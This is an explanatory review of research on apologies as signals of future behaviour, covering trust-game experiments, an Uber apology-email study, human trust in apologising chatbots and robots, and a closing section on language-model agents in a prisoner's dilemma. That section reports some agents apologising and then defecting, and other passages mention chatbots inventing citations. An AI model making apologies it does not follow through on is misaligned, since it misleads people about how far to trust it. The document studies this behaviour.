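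| Value of forgiveness to an unreliable speaker | Unreliable speakers who apologise | Chance that an apologetic speaker is reliable, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 75% |
| 6 | 60% | 60% |
| 9 | 90% | 50% |

The speakers dislike lying equally in every row, but the apology becomes less informative as the temptation grows. When most fakers stay quiet because they dislike lying, a listener is justified in believing the speaker's account of the past, but the apology is weaker evidence about the future. Someone who truthfully says "I thought the answer was Osaka" may know no more about the next question.

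People may also want to avoid disappointing someone who is counting on them, which economists call *guilt aversion*. If forgiveness shows the person apologising that the listener expects better of them, guilt aversion gives them a reason to do better. Guilt aversion would then justify forgiveness by improving later behaviour, whereas lying aversion justifies it by discouraging false apologies.

In *Promises as Commitments*, Ismayilov and Potters (2012) used promises to separate the two motives. Trustees in their experiment wrote the investor a message that had only a 50% chance of arriving. A trustee whose promise never arrived had not raised the investor's hopes, so guilt at disappointing the investor should not have influenced them. Trustees who had made a promise were still more trustworthy than those who had not, even when the promise was not delivered.

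*Why do promises affect trustworthiness, or do they?* reports a further test of whether people feel bound by their own words, as that result suggested. When the researchers prevented trustees from making promises, average trustworthiness did not fall. Apparently, people who make promises are already more trustworthy, and promising does not make them more so. An investor can still use a promise to decide whom to trust. If apologies work the same way, a listener can reasonably treat one as a sign of the speaker's type, but should not expect apologising to change what the speaker does.

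Social norms can also make people accept an apology. In the quiz, A punished partners who stayed silent more than partners who were unable to write, which is what we would expect if people think that anyone who causes harm should say sorry. As in Ho's model, punishing silence gives unreliable partners a reason to apologise too. Some people do seem to apologise strategically. *An instrumental perspective on apologizing in bargaining* (2012) reports a laboratory study in which the victim's willingness to forgive influenced whether offenders apologised, but only among offenders who were not very trusting. Where most people apologise strategically, accepting an apology rewards good manners, but the apology is little evidence of how the person will behave later.

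Listeners may also forgive out of habit. Abeler and colleagues suggest that an apology may trigger a tendency to forgive that is hard to overcome by reasoning. Fischbacher and Utikal summarise research on children which hints that people learn only gradually to distinguish between apologies. Fifth-graders accepted an apology only when they believed the harm was unintentional, while second-graders paid no attention to intent. A habit of accepting apologies is reasonable for someone surrounded by mostly honest people, but it is a poor guide to an unusual speaker because the response does not depend on who is speaking.

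The experiments do not measure how much each of these motives contributes. Together, they support believing a bare apology a little more than Ho's base model implies, provided that most people who might apologize dislike lying and have little to gain from it. The quiz came fairly close to meeting both conditions, since players wrote their own messages and A could take at most one euro from them. The eBay seller sent prepared apologies to protect its ratings, and nearly half of the customers who received one did what the seller asked.

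## What changes when an apology has a cost or makes a promise?

A speaker can add to a bare apology by giving something up, as the cupcake thief did with the fresh batch, or by saying what will happen next time. Listeners respond to both, but for different reasons. Giving something up can distinguish reliable speakers from unreliable ones, because reliable speakers may be willing to do it when unreliable ones are not. A promise may require no sacrifice, but it can make the next failure worse for the speaker, because the listener can then hold the broken promise against them as well as the failure itself.

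### What listeners count as a cost

In *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?*, Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009) asked Japanese students to judge apologies that differed in what the speaker had given up. Their theory resembles Ho's, but they add that a speaker's type can depend on the relationship. Someone who would cheat a stranger may be reliable towards an old friend, so giving something up to apologise shows the victim how much the speaker values their relationship.

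In the first experiment, 60 students imagined that a friend had borrowed their electronic dictionary and returned it too late for their homework. The friend apologised in every story, and in half of them also bought the student lunch. Students rated the apology with lunch as more sincere by 0.88 standard deviations, a large difference. However, they may just have liked the idea of a free lunch. The second experiment, with 77 students, therefore used a cost that benefited nobody. In one story, the friend cancelled a flight and bought a new ticket to apologise sooner. Students again rated the costly apology as more sincere, by a similar 1.04 standard deviations.

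In the third experiment, each of 42 students was told that a partner in another room, who did not actually exist, had divided 1,000 yen between the two of them and kept 800. Every student then got the same handwritten note, "I am sorry but I had no choice." Half believed that the partner had paid 500 yen to write it, and half believed that the partner had copied out a ready-made message for free. The students could then send a complaint. Seven of the 21 who got the free apology did so, compared with only one of the 21 who got the paid one, and that student added a remark doubting that the partner would really pay.

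Ohtsubo and Watanabe measured no behaviour other than the complaint in the three experiments. Complaining was free, and the students had no further dealings with the partner, so they risked nothing on the partner's future behaviour.

A follow-up study shows that a cost makes an apology seem more sincere only if the speaker chooses it. Students read about someone who had taken their textbook without permission and later apologised. On average, they rated the apology's sincerity 4.67 out of 5 if the person had waited an hour outside their workplace to apologise, 3.83 if the apology took no effort, and 3.41 if a train accident had stranded the person at a station for an hour. This is sensible, because a train accident delays careful and careless people alike. By the same reasoning, the money a company loses in an outage does not make its apology for the outage more credible.

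Listeners may even count the length of a word as a cost. Lev-Ari (2025), in *Sorries seem to have the harder words*, collected 50 apologies, mostly from X, along with ten ordinary posts by each of the same people. Words in the apologies were almost one letter longer on average. In a second study, 49 people ranked different versions of the same apologetic sentences and rated those with longer words, such as "exceedingly rude" instead of "very rude", as more apologetic. Lev-Ari suggests that longer words convey effort. But typing a few extra letters would hardly deter someone insincere, and a language model can produce the long version as easily as the short one. Lev-Ari used ChatGPT to write the alternative versions. A reader who takes elaborate wording as a sign of effort is therefore likely to give a machine's apology too much credit.

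### Does paying remove suspicion?

People who apologise in public are often accused of only wanting to protect their reputation. In *Walk the Talk*, Szanton, Kodipady and colleagues (2025) tested whether reparation makes such apologies more convincing. In each of three studies, 100 Americans read 16 stories in which someone of high status, such as a politician or a chief executive, did something prejudiced. The person then apologised, made reparation, did both or did neither. The table gives average ratings from the second study, on a scale from 0 to 6.

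| Response | Sincerity and remorse | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Apology only | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Reparation only | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Both | 2.9 | 3.0 |

Reparation without an apology seemed no more sincere than an apology without reparation. In the third study, the apology affected perceived sincerity slightly more than the reparation did. Reparation most clearly outperformed apology on impact, but that score is partly circular because it includes a rating of how much money the response cost. Paying reduced suspicion, but even people who both apologized and paid scored below the middle of the sincerity scale.

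In one of these stories, a musician has underpaid the only technician of colour on her staff. She makes up the lost wages, corrects the technician's pay from then on and checks everyone else's. Readers may have responded to the money she gave up, but they may also have noticed that she had made the offence harder to repeat.

### When listeners have something to lose

People who find an apology more sincere are not always more willing to forgive. In another follow-up, Ohtsubo and Watanabe told students that the friend could not have known that the action would hurt them. Students still found the costly apology more sincere (4.20 against 3.70), but their willingness to forgive was not significantly different (4.06 against 3.83). Even without a costly apology, they were already fairly willing to forgive the friend.

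In 2002, William Bottom and colleagues tested how costly apologies affect cooperation itself, using a repeated prisoner's dilemma. As Lev-Ari describes the experiment, players whose partner had betrayed them were more likely to resume cooperating if the partner apologised, and more likely still if the partner also offered penance by letting them win a round at the partner's expense. Ohtsubo and Watanabe describe the effect of an apology without penance as small but positive.

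This penance is the spoken equivalent of contrite tit for tat, where a player loses more by making amends than it gained by defecting. A faker could offer the penance and later back out, so carrying it out is a better test than offering it. If the victim withholds forgiveness until the penance is done, a faker must do it to be forgiven.

*Socio-Ecological Hypothesis of Reconciliation* (Komiya, Ozono and colleagues, 2020) compared free apologies with compensation in a noisy trust game. The 98 participants, all students in Japan, played 20 rounds. In each round, an investor and a responder both started with 30 yen. If the investor handed over the 30 yen, it tripled, and the responder then had 120 yen to keep or split equally. About a third of the time, the computer turned a decision to split into a decision to keep, so an investor who got nothing could not tell whether the responder had chosen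 to keep the money. The responder could then apologise for free, pay compensation or do nothing.

Compensation left both players with 30 yen, while a responder who split the money honestly got 60. Nobody would gain in that round by keeping all the money on purpose and then compensating, so the price is well suited to exposing cheats. It was also harsh on an honest responder who had kept the money unintentionally, since they gave up 90 yen to return 30.

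After each round, investors rated how willing they would be to trust the same partner again and to stay with them. For men and women combined, the regression implies that compensation raised this rating, on a seven-point scale, by about 2.5 points compared with doing nothing when partners changed after 20% of rounds, and by about 3.3 points when they changed after 80%. A free apology raised it by about 0.4 and 0.1 points, respectively. It makes sense that compensation had a greater effect when partners changed often, because someone who will probably leave has little to lose from a false apology. However, the ratings only measure what players would like to do, because the computer decided who stayed with whom.

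### Who is willing to pay?

To test whether a cost separates good partners from bad ones, researchers have to see who pays it, because listeners' reactions can't show this. Ho did so with a noisy trust game in which 58 people played in 125 pairings. Players could send the words "I am sorry", and Ho varied the price. They apologised in 38% of cases when the message was free, 15% when it cost 5 tokens and 3% when it cost 15. Better partners apologised more, as the signalling theory predicts. But the results for free apologies alone were not statistically significant, so the game is only weak evidence that free words separate good partners from bad ones.

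The steep fall in apologies is a problem because a high price can make each apology highly informative while leaving nearly every listener about as uncertain as before. Suppose that half of all partners are reliable, that only reliable ones will pay 15 tokens to apologise, and that 3% of all partners (6% of the reliable ones) do so. A listener who gets an apology can be certain that the partner is reliable. The other 97% of listeners hear nothing, and their belief that the partner is reliable falls only from 50% to 0.47 / 0.97, or about 48%.

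Komiya and colleagues found less reluctance to pay, but responders whose decision to split the money had been overruled by the computer still paid compensation only about 40% of the time. They more often chose the free apology. A victim who trusted only responders who paid would therefore have rejected about six in ten of those who had meant to be fair.

### An apology to 1.5 million riders

In 2017, Halperin and colleagues, three of whom worked for Uber, ran the largest experiment on apologies as signals by emailing riders in the United States about late trips. A trip counted as late if its delay, compared with the arrival time shown at booking, was among the worst 5% for its city, which usually meant at least 10 to 15 minutes. An earlier analysis found that riders with very late trips went on to spend 5–10% less than similar riders whose trips arrived on time.

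The experiment covered 1.5 million riders. An hour after a late trip, Uber sent an email that depended on the rider's group. There were four kinds of message, each with or without a $5 coupon, which makes eight groups:

- no apology;
- a basic apology, with the subject line "Oh no! Your trip took longer than we estimated";
- an admission of fault, which said of the poor estimate "that's our fault";
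- a promise, which said "we're working hard to give you arrival times that you can count on".

None of the emails used the word "sorry". The comparison group received neither an apology nor a coupon. Halperin and colleagues tracked every rider's spending for 84 days, net of discounts, so a rider who used the coupon on an $8 trip counted as spending $3. The table shows the estimated percentage difference in spending from the comparison group, after adjusting for each rider's history and for the place and time of the trip.

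| Email | 7 days | 28 days | 56 days | 84 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic apology | +0.7 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| Admission | +0.6 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Promise | −0.2 | −1.3 | −1.6 | −1.4 |
| Coupon alone | +1.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Basic apology and coupon | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.1 | +0.9 |
| Admission and coupon | +1.3 | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.1 |
| Promise and coupon | +0.8 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

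The standard errors are between 0.5 and 0.8 percentage points, so chance could easily account for the smaller differences. Apologies alone had no reliable effect. Before adjustment, riders who got the basic apology spent slightly more in the first week than the comparison group ($45.86 against $45.42), and the difference was statistically significant, but the adjusted difference of 0.7% was not significant. The coupon alone worked better, raising first-week spending by 1.5%, or about 70 cents a rider.

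### What did the apology add to the coupon?

Halperin and colleagues conclude that an apology is more effective when it costs more. But in the first week, the coupon alone did exactly as well as the coupon with a basic apology. The combination was ahead by one percentage point at 28 days, with a standard error of roughly 0.6 points, so the gap could be chance. The two were level again by the end. The study was also a weak test of wording, because riders opened only about 30% of the emails.

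One reply is that the coupon was itself an apology, because it arrived an hour after a late trip. To support this, Halperin and colleagues compared it with a $5 promotion that Uber was sending to randomly chosen riders at the time. The random promotion's estimated effect on spending was 8.3% lower. But riders could use that promotion several times within one week, while the coupon for a late trip worked only once. Since the researchers subtracted every discount from spending, repeated use could have produced much of the difference.

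A separate experiment at Via, a shared-ride company, supports this reply better. Halperin and colleagues report that giving riders $5 after a bad ride increased their spending, while $5 at a random time or an apology without money had no significant effect. However, riders responded mainly after late pick-ups and showed no response after late arrivals, which were the only kind of failure in the Uber experiment.

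Timing may therefore matter even if wording does not. Riders may have taken a coupon sent after a failure as an acknowledgement of it. But the coupon did not separate reliable companies from unreliable ones, because Uber was the only sender and chose the recipients at random. It was also a poor candidate for a costly signal, because riders who got it spent more even after the discount. If a coupon brings in more than it gives away, a company that does not intend to improve its estimates also has good reason to send one. A coupon would separate the two kinds of company only if unreliable ones lost money by sending it, for instance because their customers used the discount and then left after the next late trip.

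Other predictions from Ho's theory had mixed results. The theory predicts that apologies help least after moderate delays, because riders take a moderate delay as a sign of a bad company but blame a very long one on traffic. The data followed this pattern when riders received an apology with a coupon, but also, less clearly, when they received only a coupon, so the pattern is not evidence about apologising in words. The theory also predicts that apologies work best on new customers, because their opinions are still unsettled. An apology with a coupon did seem to work best on riders with no more than ten past trips, but an apology alone seemed to work worst on them, and both estimates were imprecise.

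### The price of the next failure

The promise email did worse than the other messages. Riders who received it without a coupon spent 1.6% less over 56 days than riders who heard nothing, a difference that Halperin and colleagues report as significant only at the 10% level. Adding the promise to the coupon appeared to cancel the coupon's benefit. These results fit the idea that riders expected Uber to keep its promise. Riders in the comparison group took 2.85 trips in the first week, or about 23 in 56 days at that pace. If one trip in 20 is late, the average rider has about one more late trip in that time, and a rider who was told that arrival times would improve has more reason to resent it.

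However, the estimates for the other two emails without a coupon fell at least as much as the estimate for the promise between the 7-day and 84-day figures, so the decline may have nothing to do with the promise. An email about a late trip also reminds the rider that the trip was late.

Halperin and colleagues tested repeated apologies on some of the riders who had further late trips. After a second late trip, half received another apology and half did not. After a third late trip, half of those who had received two apologies got a third. The first apology with a coupon had raised spending over the next seven days by about 2%. The second made no significant difference. Riders who received a third apology with a coupon spent less and took fewer trips than riders who had also had three late trips but received only two apologies with coupons. Their spending was lower even before subtracting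 the discounts.

In their view, each apology acts as a promise, so a company that fails again after apologising damages its reputation more than if it had never apologised. This comparison does not test that explanation directly, because both groups had already received two apologies and then had another late trip, so Uber had broken the same implied promises to both. The groups differed only in whether they received the third email, and spending fell within a week of it, before most riders would have had a fourth late trip. Perhaps riders found a third apology insulting, or concluded that Uber knew about the problem and was not fixing it. A direct test would compare riders who had received one earlier apology with riders who had received none, after the same number of late trips and with no new email to either group.

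### Broken promises in the laboratory

A laboratory study comes closer to isolating the damage done by a broken promise. In *Promises and lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006), 262 people played a seven-round trust game. In each round the player had $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. If passed, it tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. (The player could also keep $3 and give up the rest, but few did.) The partner, who was fictitious, returned nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in every later one. Players learned its decision even in rounds when they had passed nothing.

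Half of the players got a message before round 1 saying the partner would return $12, and another before round 2 saying this time it really would. The other half got neither. Before round 3, players received an apology, a promise to return $9 in every round, both or neither. In the apology, the partner admitted that it had "really screwed up" and said it was very sorry, but didn't mention the future. The average earnings in the paper imply that players passed the money in the following shares of decisions in rounds 3 to 6.

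| Message before round 3 | No earlier promises | Two broken promises |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 57% | 36% |
| Apology | 62% | 39% |
| Promise | 85% | 47% |
| Apology and promise | 79% | 50% |

In both columns, the partner returned nothing twice and then became fair, but players who had heard it promise $12 trusted it much less afterwards. Schweitzer and colleagues estimate that, among players who got no message before round 3, the broken promises would reduce the long-run share who pass the money by 37 percentage points, even if the partner kept behaving well.

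Some of that distrust may come from losing money, because the false promises worked at first. Among the players who later got neither message, those who heard the promises passed the money 71% of the time in the first two rounds, compared with 45% for those who heard nothing. The players who heard the promises therefore lost more money and also had more reason to think the partner dishonest.

A promise was much more effective when the partner had not already broken one. In round 3, before the partner had done anything fair, it raised the share of players who passed the money by 58 percentage points. After two broken promises, the same words raised it by only about 7 points. Players who had heard no earlier promise seem to have treated this one as new information, although the partner could have made it whatever it planned to do. By round 6, the promise no longer made a significant difference,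 because seeing the partner return $9 three times had made players more willing to pass the money even without a promise.

The apology alone had no significant effect, but that result is less reliable. Schweitzer and colleagues ran the two apology-only groups at a later date, and one of them was less trusting from the start. Its members passed the money 32% of the time in the first two rounds, before they had received any message, compared with 45% in the matching group without an apology. This lower starting point could hide a modest benefit. The comparison between promises with and without an apology doesn't have this problem, and it showed no clear benefit from adding the apology. Players seem to have learned little from an apology about the past that they needed for their next decision.

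Since the partner always kept the promise it made before round 3, the study does not measure how players react when someone apologises and then fails again. It does show how much a real partner would have gained from the earlier false promises. Among players who received no message before round 3, a partner who lied would have earned $12.92 a round in the first two rounds, compared with $8.30 for one who took the money without promising anything, a lead of $9.24 in total. In the next four rounds the liar would have earned $3.31 a round, compared with $5.20 for the other partner, which cuts the lead to $1.68. One more round like those would have erased the lead, so the players' distrust would have deterred only a partner who expected to stay for at least seven rounds.

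## How do people respond when a machine apologises?

Researchers who study machine apologies measure how much people like the apology or the system, how much they say they trust the system, and how much they continue to rely on it. Only reliance exposes people to the system's next mistake, and it does not always rise when liking or reported trust does. An apology can also affect liking and confidence in a machine's abilities differently. Harland and colleagues, whose review concentrates on studies from 2020 to 2023, cite an earlier experiment in which an apology made a machine likeable again but did less to restore its apparent intelligence.

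### What people prefer to hear

In *Who's Sorry Now*, Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025) showed 162 people short conversations in which a chatbot let down a fictional user called Alice. It gave the wrong time for a reservation, invented a research citation, or suggested nursing or teaching as a career, apparently because she was a woman. Participants then chose between pairs of apologies. The rote apology was "I'm sorry". The explanatory one added a cause, and the empathic one described the harm the mistake could do. The same correction followed all three.

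Participants preferred the explanatory apology overall, and their preference was clear for the reservation. After the biased advice, they preferred the empathic apology. The explanatory apology, which mentioned stereotypes in the training data, was not significantly more popular than the rote one. No preference was statistically significant after the invented citation. About half of those who chose an explanatory apology said they valued the explanation, while 12% of those who rejected one saw it as making excuses or shifting blame.

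A good explanation can be a reason to rely on a system less. After inventing the citation, the chatbot explained that it writes from patterns in its training data without checking facts, and then offered another citation. If the explanation is right, Alice should check the new citation too. The explanation for the reservation, a missed time zone, is more useful because she can look out for that mistake. Alice was satisfied with the correction in every version and the conversation ended there, so participants had no later answers to judge. They chose the apology they liked best, which may not be the one that would best help them decide when to trust the chatbot.

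Explanations and admissions of responsibility are among the parts of an apology that researchers test most often. Other parts, including admitting a moral fault and asking for forgiveness, are less explored, according to a review by Harland and colleagues that Ashktorab and colleagues cite.

### Trust on a questionnaire

The clearest evidence that words alone can change trust comes from *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* (Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves, 2024), which kept the machine's later performance the same whichever message people saw. The 300 participants judged a simulated AI's identifications of either animals or shapes. Some items were familiar, such as a horse or a circle, while others were too obscure for participants to tell whether the AI was right. The AI got 8 of the first 10 items right, 2 of the next 10 and 8 of the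 last 10. Before the last 10, participants saw an apology, a promise to do better, a denial of responsibility, an announcement that the model had improved, or nothing.

The table shows how much each message changed final trust ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with no message. The figures are calculated from the differences that Pareek and colleagues report between pairs of messages.

| Message | Shapes | Animals |
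|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Apology | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Promise | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Denial | −0.2 | −0.3 |

For comparison, the run of mistakes had lowered trust by about 0.7 points. Only the announced update did significantly better than silence. With 30 people per message in each task, the experiment was too small to show whether an apology adds 0.3 points. About 90 people per message would give a good chance of detecting a difference of that size.

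Although there was no update, people who saw the announcement of one ended up trusting the AI more than they had after the first 10 items. The AI was exactly as accurate after the announcement as it had been in those first 10 items, and it had done badly in between. It improved just as much after the denial. A company can announce an update as easily as it can apologise, so this result is worrying for anyone who hopes that listeners will discount cheap talk.

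Pareek and colleagues also recorded whether participants agreed with each of the AI's identifications. The odds that participants accepted an answer about an obscure item were about 1.6 times as high when the AI had just got a familiar item right. But Pareek and colleagues report the messages' effect only on trust ratings, so their results do not show whether people reassured by the update also followed the AI more often. Participants received US$4, and misplaced trust did not reduce this payment.

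### Trust in practice

Turel and Cui measured reliance directly in two experiments, which the software vendor OwnYourAI summarises in *Apologizing artificial intelligence*. Participants estimated weights or scored attractiveness with advice from an AI or a human expert. The measure was *weight of advice*, which is how far people move from their first estimate towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. Someone who first guesses 60 kg, hears 80 and settles on 72 has a weight of advice of 0.6.

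After giving some accurate advice, the advisor made an obvious error and apologised. Weight of advice fell by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human. Afterwards, the person in the example would move 3 kg towards the AI's estimate, or about 5 kg towards the human's. But stated confidence in the advice did not fall significantly more for the AI than for the human. A simple apology from the AI did not significantly restore either reliance or confidence.

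In the weight task, an apology that blamed something outside the AI restored more reliance than one that admitted a limitation of the AI itself. The vendor's summary reports an F-statistic of 55.27, which suggests that the difference was not due to chance but does not show how large it was. The external excuse was that the information fed into the AI had not included similar images, and the internal one was that the tool did not yet support certain features of the image. In both cases the AI is likely to fail again on images of that kind, so people had little reason to rely on it more after one excuse than the other.

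Kim and Song had found something similar in 2021. According to Pareek and colleagues, that experiment showed that blaming an outside cause restored more trust in a machine-like agent, while accepting the blame restored more trust in a human-like one. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, a study of 37 people, participants found agents more intelligent and likeable when the agents took the blame and apologised sincerely than when they blamed others. If these results hold more widely, the wording that makes people like a machine may differ from the wording that makes them rely on it, and neither makes its next answer more accurate.

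Stated trust also did not match behaviour in research on conversational agents that misunderstood users. Konopka and Wiesche (2025), in *Can “AI” Repair Trust?*, found that an apology increased trust compared with no repair. So did technical remedies, such as showing what had influenced the agent's answer, and the human-like and technical approaches did not differ significantly overall. A later article by the same researchers, summarised in TU Dortmund's *Publication of a Study on AI Explainability and Trust Repair*, reports an experiment with 261 people. The two approaches again restored stated trust about equally, but significantly more people kept using the agent after a technical explanation.

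Asking people what they intend to do may not solve the problem. In *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, one piece of inaccurate advice lowered trust and the intention to rely on the advisor by similar amounts among 294 participants. Answers about trust and intention on the same questionnaire may well match each other more closely than either matches what people do.

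### When the mistakes continue

Most of these experiments include only one apology. An earlier experiment by Esterwood and Robert, reported by the World Economic Forum (2023), tested repeated failures. Its 240 participants worked with a robot that made three mistakes and responded with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. After the third mistake, none of these fully restored the robot's trustworthiness. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a review of research on robots, reports that trust drops more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than after simpler attempts at repair. People reacted in much the same way to the partner who broke promises in Schweitzer and colleagues' trust game.

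More recent work also suggests that people distinguish an apology from a record of success. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot's apology partially repaired trust, and improved people's view of its communication more than their view of its competence. Participants became less willing to give it work again after as few as two errors. Optimistic participants tolerated a single error and were largely indifferent to the apology, while pessimistic ones cared more about seeing the robot correct itself.

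This caution is sensible, but people can count failures only if they notice them, and a chatbot's mistakes are often harder to see than a robot's. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people don't notice the mistakes. In the study, which didn't involve apologies, participants discussed five reasoning questions with an AI that argued for the right answer always, half the time or never.

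When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the AI that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 21%. Without this feedback, the AI that had always been right persuaded them 38% of the time and the one that had always been wrong 48%. People relied heavily on the AI from the start and became more cautious only when they had evidence of its errors. In another of the experiments, participants trusted AI advisors more than human ones, which may help explain why reliance on Turel and Cui's AI started higher and so could fall further.

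For someone without feedback, an apology may be the only sign that anything went wrong. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, had 120 people chat with a bot called Drew, which made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later Drew, an expert chatbot or a web page corrected the claim. All three corrections changed people's beliefs about equally. But people rated Drew's trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7 when it corrected itself and 4.8 when another source did, and the gap in perceived expertise was similar.

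Some participants took the correction as a sign that Drew was honest or able to check facts, although Sen and Lee had planned it in advance and Drew had not discovered anything. Someone who learns that a chatbot has misled them has reason to check its other claims, whoever points out the mistake. Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction did not damage Drew's credibility, but they compared the groups only after the correction, so the ratings cannot show whether people trusted Drew less than before they knew about the mistake.

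*Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a similar benefit from openness among people who built LEGO cars with help from a chat-based assistant. They trusted the assistant more if it told them about its mistakes, and telling them early tended to work better. The paper describes such messages as important for calibrating trust, but an increase in trust improves calibration only if people had trusted the assistant too little.

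### Apologies that people write with AI

If effort gives an apology its value, the same words should count for less when readers know that a machine wrote them for the person apologising. Glikson and Asscher examined this possibility in *AI-mediated apology in a multilingual work context*, using three studies based on a conflict between colleagues. They reasoned that an emotional message may seem less authentic if the sender used AI to communicate it, and that this could make the recipient less willing to forgive.

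A New Zealand court faced the same question in 2026, when Judge Tom Gilbert sentenced a woman for arson and other offences. Futurism reports that she had sent one apology letter to him and one for the victims. According to the ABA Journal's *Judge skeptical over remorse of defendant who used AI*, he asked two AI tools to draft a letter expressing remorse to a judge, and concluded from the results that AI had written hers. Her lawyer had asked for a 10% reduction in the sentence. The judge allowed 5%, which he called "reasonably generous", and she received 27 months in prison, according to Briefly's *Woman Uses AI to Apologize for Burning Down House, Biting Cop*.

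The judge's experiment was a test for pooling. Someone with no remorse could have produced much the same letters in a few seconds, so the letters were poor evidence that the defendant felt any. She may still have felt remorse, because a remorseful person who writes badly might also ask for help.

The case cannot show whether effort made the difference, because using AI changes both how hard the sender worked and who chose the words. Copying a model letter from a book also takes little effort, while someone might spend an evening revising an AI draft until it expressed what they meant. The comparison between Ohtsubo and Watanabe's 500-yen and free apologies has the same ambiguity, because only the free one was copied. A better test would show everyone the same letter and independently vary whether they were told it took five minutes or two hours and whether they were told the sender used AI.

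### Measuring unearned trust

An apology creates unearned trust if it makes people rely on a system more than its later performance justifies. Harland and colleagues warn that too much trust puts users at risk, while too little keeps them from using a system that would help them. They also point out that an apology can help people calibrate their trust, for example by revealing a system's limitations. So a good apology should sometimes make people trust an unreliable system less.

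Pareek and colleagues found that different messages led to different levels of trust in an equally accurate AI, which comes close to demonstrating unearned trust. At least some of those levels must have been wrong, but the experiment cannot show which, because people who saw no message may have trusted the AI too little, and no rating on a seven-point scale is the correct one for an AI that is right 80% of the time.

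A better study would give participants a choice with a right answer. Suppose that on each of 40 questions they can either accept the AI's answer, which pays $1 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong, or take a guaranteed 70 cents. They should accept the AI's answer only if it is right more than 70% of the time. The AI makes several visible errors in the first 10 questions. The researchers then randomly assign each participant to see no message, a plain notice of the errors, a brief apology or an elaborate one. The plain notice is necessary because an apology also tells people that something went wrong.

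In a separate random draw, the researchers set the AI's accuracy on the last 30 questions at 50%, 70% or 90%. Suppose the elaborate apology leads people to accept six more answers than the plain notice does, whatever the accuracy.

| Later accuracy | Average gain from each extra answer accepted | Effect of the apology on earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −$0.20 | −$1.20 |
| 70% | $0 | $0 |
| 90% | +$0.20 | +$1.20 |

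A questionnaire might show the same increase in trust in all three groups, even though the apology would cost people money in one group and make them money in another. The researchers could also ask participants how many of the next 10 answers they expect to be right. They could compare that forecast directly with the AI's accuracy, which they can't do with a rating from 1 to 7.

Half of the participants should see the correct answer after each question. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that this half would learn how accurate the AI was, so the apology would gradually matter less. The other half might keep accepting answers from an AI that was right only 50% of the time.

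In this study, chance determines the AI's later accuracy, so the apology is no guide to it. The apology therefore doesn't justify relying on the AI more, even in the 90% group, where doing so happens to help. Outside the laboratory, systems that apologise well might also be the ones that improve, in which case people would be right to respond to a good apology.

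## Do language-model agents do what their apologies say?

Ufeoshi and colleagues tested whether language-model agents that apologise then behave better. They gave the agents a chance to apologise in a prisoner's dilemma and recorded their next move. The experiments ran between August and October 2026 on the commercial models GPT-5.5, Mistral Large 3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model played only against a copy of itself.

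### One past round, one apology, one more move

For each pair of agents, the researchers chose one of the four possible outcomes of a round and told the agents it had happened, without having them play it. Each agent then decided whether to apologise and, if so, wrote a message of up to 30 words. It also picked a reason for its decision from a list that included remorse, repairing trust, future benefit and having no responsibility. After seeing what the other had written, each agent chose whether to cooperate or defect in the next round, which ended the experiment.

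Scores were penalties, so agents were meant to prefer low ones. In the standard version, two cooperators got 2 each and two defectors got 6 each, while a lone defector got 0 and its partner got 10. A "mild" version raised the penalty for mutual defection to 8, and a "harsh" version also raised the penalty for mutual cooperation to 5. The agents knew defection only as Option A and cooperation only as Option B.

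The 8,640 records cover ten repetitions of every combination of model, version and history. In 480 of them, the agents knew only the last outcome. In 7,680, the researchers also described one earlier round and said who had apologised after it. In the remaining 480, an apologising agent could pay compensation.

### Who apologised, and for what

GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected, and rarely otherwise. Claude's and Mistral's apologies depended less on whether they had defected. When the agents knew about an earlier round, Claude apologised only 14 percentage points more often after exploiting its partner than after being exploited. The gap was 95 points for GPT-5.5 and 97 for Gemini. Mistral apologised 11 points *more* often when it was the victim. When Mistral knew only the last outcome, it apologised every time in both situations.

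One of Mistral's stock messages was "I regret my choice and aim to rebuild trust for future cooperation." In each of two records that Ufeoshi and colleagues print, the exploiter and its victim both wrote exactly this sentence. Both exploiters then cooperated and both victims defected, so a reader could not have told from the message whether its sender would cooperate.

After exploiting its partner, Claude apologised about 70% of the time if both agents had apologised in the earlier round, but only 23% of the time if it alone had. It also sometimes apologised after mutual cooperation, though in the experiment without compensation it did so only in the harsh version, where cooperating still brought a penalty of 5. These apologies seem to express disappointment with the result, since neither agent had done anything wrong.

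### Follow-through after defecting

An apology matters most when the speaker has just exploited a cooperative partner. The table shows the speaker's next move in those cases when the apology came without compensation.

| Model | Apologiser cooperated | Its partner cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

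About half of Mistral's apologies in this situation were fake, as were about a quarter of Claude's. Claude cooperated only 41% of the time when it did not apologise, so its apologies gave some indication of what it would do next. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised so consistently that there were too few cases without an apology for a comparison.

In other situations, an apology from the same models could be a sign that they were less likely to cooperate. When its partner had exploited it, Claude cooperated about 48% of the time after apologising and 68% of the time after staying silent. When both Mistral agents had defected, the one that apologised cooperated 49% of the time, and the one that did not apologise cooperated 94% of the time.

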